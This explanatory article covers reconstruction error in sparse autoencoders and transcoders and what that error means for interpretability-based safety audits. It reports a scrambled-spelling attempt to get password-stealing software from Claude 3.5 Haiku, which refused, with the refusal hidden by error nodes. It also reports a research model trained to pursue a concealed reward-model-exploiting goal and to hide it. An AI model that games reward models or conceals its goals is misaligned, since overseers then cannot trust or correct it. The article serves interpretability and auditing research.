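Reconstruction error matters most when researchers replace several parts of a language model at once, because each replacement passes its errors on to the next. It matters less when they use a few latents to find or change one thing, since they can leave the rest of the activation unchanged. In a safety audit, the error can matter less for finding a problem than for ruling one out.

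### Replacing every MLP

An SAE shows what a vector contains at one point in the target model, but not how the layers computed it. To study the computation, researchers often use transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder's latents replace the MLP's neurons, so a researcher can calculate how much one latent contributes to another in a later layer.

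Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z_{\ell'}$$

where z_ℓ′ holds the latent values at layer ℓ′, and each matrix W_dec holds the directions that those latents write to layer ℓ. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. One latent can then do work that would otherwise take a chain of similar latents in separate per-layer transcoders.

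Replacing every MLP output with these reconstructions gives what Anthropic calls a replacement model. Its attention layers work as before, but each transcoder layer now receives inputs distorted by earlier replacements, though it was trained only on inputs from the intact model.

Suppose a model has 17 MLPs and replacing each one adds an error of length 1 to the residual stream. The total error has length √17, or about 4, if the errors are all perpendicular to each other, and 17 if they all point the same way. If they all point the same way and each layer also enlarges the error it receives by 10%, the total reaches (1.1¹⁷ − 1)/0.1, or about 41.

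Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement model for an 18-layer research model with 17 MLPs. With 10 million latents, it predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. They used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token but gave it less than 80% probability. The match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easier tokens. But two models can agree on the most likely token and still assign considerably different probabilities. The match rate rose with the number of latents and was higher for cross-layer transcoders than for per-layer ones.

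The 50% figure doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, for which the researchers trained a separate cross-layer transcoder. The largest dictionaries for the two models compare as follows:

| Target model | Latents | L0 | Training tokens | Normalized reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 3 billion | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 16 billion | 21.7% |

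Haiku's dictionary had three times as many latents as the research model's and used almost three times as many per token, yet its error was nearly twice as high. This would make sense if more capable models are harder to reconstruct. But the training text for Haiku's dictionary also included fine-tuning data, whereas the research model's dictionary used only pretraining text, and Haiku's size isn't public.

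Few people have trained cross-layer transcoders on large open models, partly because it takes so much compute. The decoder connects every pair of layers, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100 GPU, and one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released per-layer transcoders for every size of Gemma 3 they covered, but cross-layer ones only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

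### Error nodes

A replacement model that often gives different answers is a poor basis for explaining the original. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which adds back whatever the transcoder missed:

$$y_\ell = \hat{y}_\ell + \varepsilon_\ell$$

For a given prompt, the local replacement model adds a correction ε_ℓ at each layer ℓ, a fixed vector equal to the reconstruction error at that layer. It also keeps the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values, so it reproduces the original model's activations and predictions on that prompt exactly.

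The match holds only for the prompt on which the correction was computed, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes for transcoders corrected in the same way. Suppose an MLP outputs (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2.5, 1). Adding the correction (0.5, 0) reproduces the MLP's output. If the MLP outputs (1, 1) on another prompt and the transcoder predicts (1.2, 1), adding the same correction gives (1.7, 1), which is further from the MLP's output than the uncorrected prediction. The exact match on the original prompt doesn't measure the dictionary's quality, because even a transcoder that always output zeros would match exactly once its error was added back.

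The researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the likely output tokens and the correction vectors, and each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. The correction vectors serve as error nodes, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already suggested adding to account for what transcoders miss. An error node has only outgoing edges, so researchers can't trace where it came from. They can't interpret it either, though it may supply much of a later latent's value.

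Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from latents and tokens rather than from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt's tokens. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents scored 0.78 and 0.37.

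The replacement scores differ so much more because the unexplained shares compound along a path. A dictionary that accounts for most of the input at each step can therefore still leave much of the full explanation missing. On another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If the cross-layer transcoder accounts for 80% of the input at every step, about 60% (0.8^2.3) is still accounted for after 2.3 steps. For the per-layer transcoders, at 78% per step, the figure after 3.7 steps is about 40%. These estimates mix figures from two prompts, but they are close to the measured scores.

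Error nodes sometimes hide what a safety researcher would want to see. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the latents involved in the refusal. They weren't surprised, since the text was so unlike the transcoder's usual inputs. But people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text on purpose.

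Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a range of Haiku's behaviors and estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Reconstruction error is one reason for the failures, but even with an error-free transcoder, the graphs wouldn't explain why attention moves information from one token to another. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question, for example, the graph showed it copying the letter of the correct option but not how it had identified that option.

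### Low error without the right mechanism

A dictionary can also reconstruct activations accurately while misrepresenting how the target model computes them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model that computes simple logical functions in several steps. The cross-layer transcoder replaced these steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same results.

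The sparsity penalty can encourage this. If the target model computes A in one layer and uses it to compute B in the next, an accurate description of the computation needs a latent for each. But a single early latent that writes both results directly may have a lower penalty, and the reconstruction can be just as good.

Something similar may happen in language models. When Ameisen and colleagues had their research model complete an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, the per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other across layers, and if the target model does this too, the simpler graph does not show it.

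To test for such differences, the researchers made the same small change to the activations in the target model and in its local replacement, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The mismatch grew over further layers. Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error, but they reproduced the direction of the effects slightly less accurately and the magnitude less accurately.

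The graphs still made useful predictions. On 20 prompts, the researchers switched off each latent in turn and measured how much later latents changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. An explanation can therefore identify which latents matter without reliably simulating the target model.

### Training on the model's predictions

Ordinary SAE training counts all squared error equally, but its effect on the target model depends on direction. For a small error δ, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* approximates the change in loss as

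$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot \delta$$

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. If g is (0.3, 0.01), an error of one unit along the first axis adds 0.3 nats and an error of one unit along the second adds 0.01, although both have the same squared length.

End-to-end training takes this difference into account. Researchers splice the SAE's reconstruction into the target model during training, compare the resulting predictions with the original ones, and adjust the SAE to bring them closer. The target model's weights don't change. This takes more compute than ordinary training because every step runs the rest of the target model and sends gradients back through it.

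For a few of their dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues used a cheaper version, which Braun and colleagues had introduced in 2024 and Karvonen refined in 2025. They first trained the SAE in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it briefly on squared error and KL divergence together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

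MSE is the reconstruction loss, β sets the importance of the KL term, and training treats α as a constant when it computes gradients. (The full formula also adds a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero.) Substituting α into the gradient gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{1+\beta}\left(\frac{\nabla\text{MSE}}{\text{MSE}} + \beta\,\frac{\nabla\text{KL}}{\text{KL}}\right)$$

so the fine-tuning weighs percentage changes against each other. With β = 1, it favors a small adjustment that lowers the KL divergence by 2% even if the squared error rises by 1%. The fine-tuned SAE may end up with about the same reconstruction error as before, but with less of it in the directions that affect the model's predictions.

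Preserving a model's predictions better doesn't necessarily make its computation easier to trace. In a joint replication by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained several kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 and scored the resulting graphs on 260 prompts. End-to-end fine-tuning lowered the replacement model's KL divergence from GPT-2 but, to their surprise, did not improve the replacement score. Perhaps fine-tuning mostly moved the error into directions that don't affect later layers, and the latents represented no more of the computation than before.

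The same study found a similar result for skip transcoders, which add a direct linear connection from the MLP's input to its output. They had lower reconstruction error than ordinary transcoders at the same sparsity, but not better replacement scores. But in a test on one prompt with Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections let fewer latents account for the same share of influence. Whether the extra accuracy helps may depend on the target model or how researchers score the graph.

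End-to-end training is also limited for safety work because it averages the KL divergence over ordinary training text. A concept that rarely affects the next token therefore gets little weight, even if it could be dangerous when it does.

### Does lower error make a dictionary more useful?

The developers of SAEBench reported in 2025 that a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity did not reliably improve a dictionary's scores on the benchmark's other tests. Ghosh and colleagues later used the same benchmark in their tests of training data. Loss recovered leveled off early, but the other scores followed different patterns:

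| Test | What it measures | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent can identify a known concept | Little change |
| Absorption | Whether other latents take over part of a concept's main latent | Often worse |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description predicts when a latent activates | No consistent direction |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing latents stops a classifier from using a misleading cue | No consistent direction |
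| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing latents for one class leaves other classes alone | Little change |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one attribute of an entity and not others | No consistent direction |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject only | Large changes that depend on the SAE |

This is only a weak test of whether fidelity matters, because most of the SAEs scored similarly on loss recovered. Ghosh and colleagues got a clearer contrast by training some SAEs on a random sample of activations and others on a sample chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied sample included more unusually long activation vectors.

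Random samples gave better reconstruction and generally better results when the researchers edited latents, but varied samples gave latents that were easier to describe in 79% of the matched comparisons. So better reconstruction did not make a dictionary more useful in every way. In Goodfire's experience, less accurate dictionaries often work better for steering, which is another reason not to choose a dictionary by reconstruction error alone.

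*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* argues that people who use SAEs as safety monitors should judge them mainly by the loss after splicing. In its tests with k = 8, explained variance was 81% for the smaller Pythia model and 96% for the larger one, but splicing raised the smaller model's loss by 66% and the larger model's by 76%. Longer training halved the increase for the smaller model.

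A monitor that uses only an SAE's latents never puts the reconstruction into the target model. Preserving the model's predictions is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the SAE to have a good latent for the monitored concept. The best test of a monitor is whether it detects examples of the behavior it's supposed to detect.

When researchers can name a concept in advance, they can also use a simpler method, a linear probe. This is a small classifier trained on the original activations, including everything an SAE would leave out. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes text classification studies with conflicting results on whether SAE latents do better than the original activations. In one, the latents' apparent advantage shrank when the researchers gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine information from several tokens.

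SAEs also compete with direct methods for steering. The same survey reports a test in which researchers tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. They computed a steering direction from the difference between average activations, either directly or through an SAE. The direct method scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, and the SAE method scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so we can't attribute the whole gap to reconstruction error. Still, the result gives no reason to accept that error when a direct method is available.

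The case for using an SAE instead of a probe is stronger when researchers don't know which concepts to look for. Training a probe requires labeled examples of a concept, but an SAE can reveal concepts researchers hadn't thought of.

### Ruling out a dangerous concept

Suppose an auditor examines a model for signs of deception and no latent associated with deception activates. The model may not be deceiving anyone, but the dictionary might also lack a latent for that kind of deception, or the information might be in the reconstruction error. According to the survey, even if the dictionary has a latent for the concept, that latent can stay inactive when the information is present, because more specialized latents can activate in its place.

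Adding latents to a dictionary may reduce the reconstruction error but make any single latent less reliable as an alarm. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, although many latents promoted the word in particular contexts. Latents tended to be more specific in larger dictionaries.

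How much a clean result should reassure the auditor depends on how often the method would catch a real problem. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous before the audit, s the chance that the audit detects the danger if it exists, and f the chance of a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

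For example, suppose the probability of a real problem before the audit (p) is 10%, and the audit's false-positive rate (f) is 2%. Finding nothing lowers the probability of a problem only to 7.4% if the audit would catch 30% of real problems, but to 0.6% if it would catch 95%.

Nobody has measured s for dictionary-based audits of dangerous models. Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, think it's low. They write that such an audit has a very significant likelihood of missing the important computation, and that finding no problem would be only "a very modest update against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous". Templeton and colleagues had also acknowledged that they lacked rigorous ways to test whether their latents captured Claude 3 Sonnet's computation.

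Two of the Haiku studies show how hard it is to interpret a missing latent. In about half of the rhyming poems Haiku wrote, Lindsey and colleagues found latents for a possible final word active before the line began, which suggested that the model was planning ahead. In the other poems, Haiku might not have planned, or the dictionary might have missed the plan. When Haiku gave an answer for the cosine of a large number, the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers couldn't rule out one that their method missed.

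The sceptical argument is stronger if the missing part grows with the target model. In the Pythia tests from *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, keeping the loss increase to 10% at a middle layer required about 117 active latents in the 70-million-parameter model and 188 in the 410-million-parameter one. Undertraining probably affects that comparison to some extent. We also have no established way to convert reconstruction error into s. Doubling the error might halve the chance of detecting deception, or it might have no effect because the extra error concerns punctuation.

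Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't be enough for a guarantee, because the auditor would still have to interpret the latents correctly, and the results would apply only to the inputs audited.

### What partial dictionaries can find

Dictionaries are much better suited to finding a problem than to ruling one out. With the same assumptions as before (p = 10%, s = 30% and f = 2%), an alarm raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 63%:

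$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.02} = 0.625$$

A method that misses most problems can still be worth using if it rarely raises a false alarm. False alarms are a concern, however. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception and power-seeking, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A latent that activates whenever the model reads a detective story would raise many false alarms if it were used to detect lying by the model.

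Reconstruction error also does less harm when researchers edit latents than when they splice in a whole reconstruction. If editing changes the latent values from z to z′, they can apply only that change to the activation:

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

Everything the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in x. With no edit, x′ equals x and the target model runs exactly as before, which avoids the drop in performance that made GPT-4 comparable to a model trained with 10% of its compute.

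Lindsey and colleagues used such edits to check their explanation of how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph suggested that latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which help produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated ones for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They could confirm that this step affected the answer without a complete account of Haiku's activations.

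The case most relevant to safety involves a model that another team had trained to have a hidden goal. The model tried to get high scores from reward models, which rate responses during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. One supposed bias was toward poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The team also trained the model not to reveal this goal.

With a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million latents, Lindsey and colleagues found a latent for reward-model biases. It activated in all 100 of their short test conversations between a human and an assistant, but in only one when they presented the same questions without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related latents lowered the probability of starting an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In another conversation, nearly all sampled responses included added advice to call 911 or to vote, and suppressing the latents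 almost eliminated both kinds of advice.

This shows that an incomplete dictionary can expose a hidden goal, but the researchers had two advantages that an auditor of an ordinary model would lack. They already knew the goal, and the dictionary's training text included the invented documents that had taught the model about the biases, which made the dictionary more likely to have a latent for them.

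The explanation was also incomplete. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, another of the biases, the latents for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to the answer. Most of the influence came through other latents associated with recipes. Suppressing the bias latents still changed the answer to "vegetables", so an auditor could easily have concluded that they were the main cause.

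Ameisen and colleagues often had to push latents well below zero, not just switch them off, to change a model's answer. They suspect this is because the latents capture only part of each mechanism. This weakens the claim that an investigation needs only the relevant latents, since some of the relevant activity may be in the error.

Researchers disagree more about what to do next than about these facts. In the joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues argue that existing tools, although imperfect, are good enough to answer many important questions, and that the field should put more effort into using them. McDougall and colleagues at Google say they are now less excited about new SAE designs than about practical uses such as debugging strange behavior. They also list as an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much that matters in practice. One way to study this would be to hide different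 goals in models of several sizes and count how many auditors find without being told what to look for.
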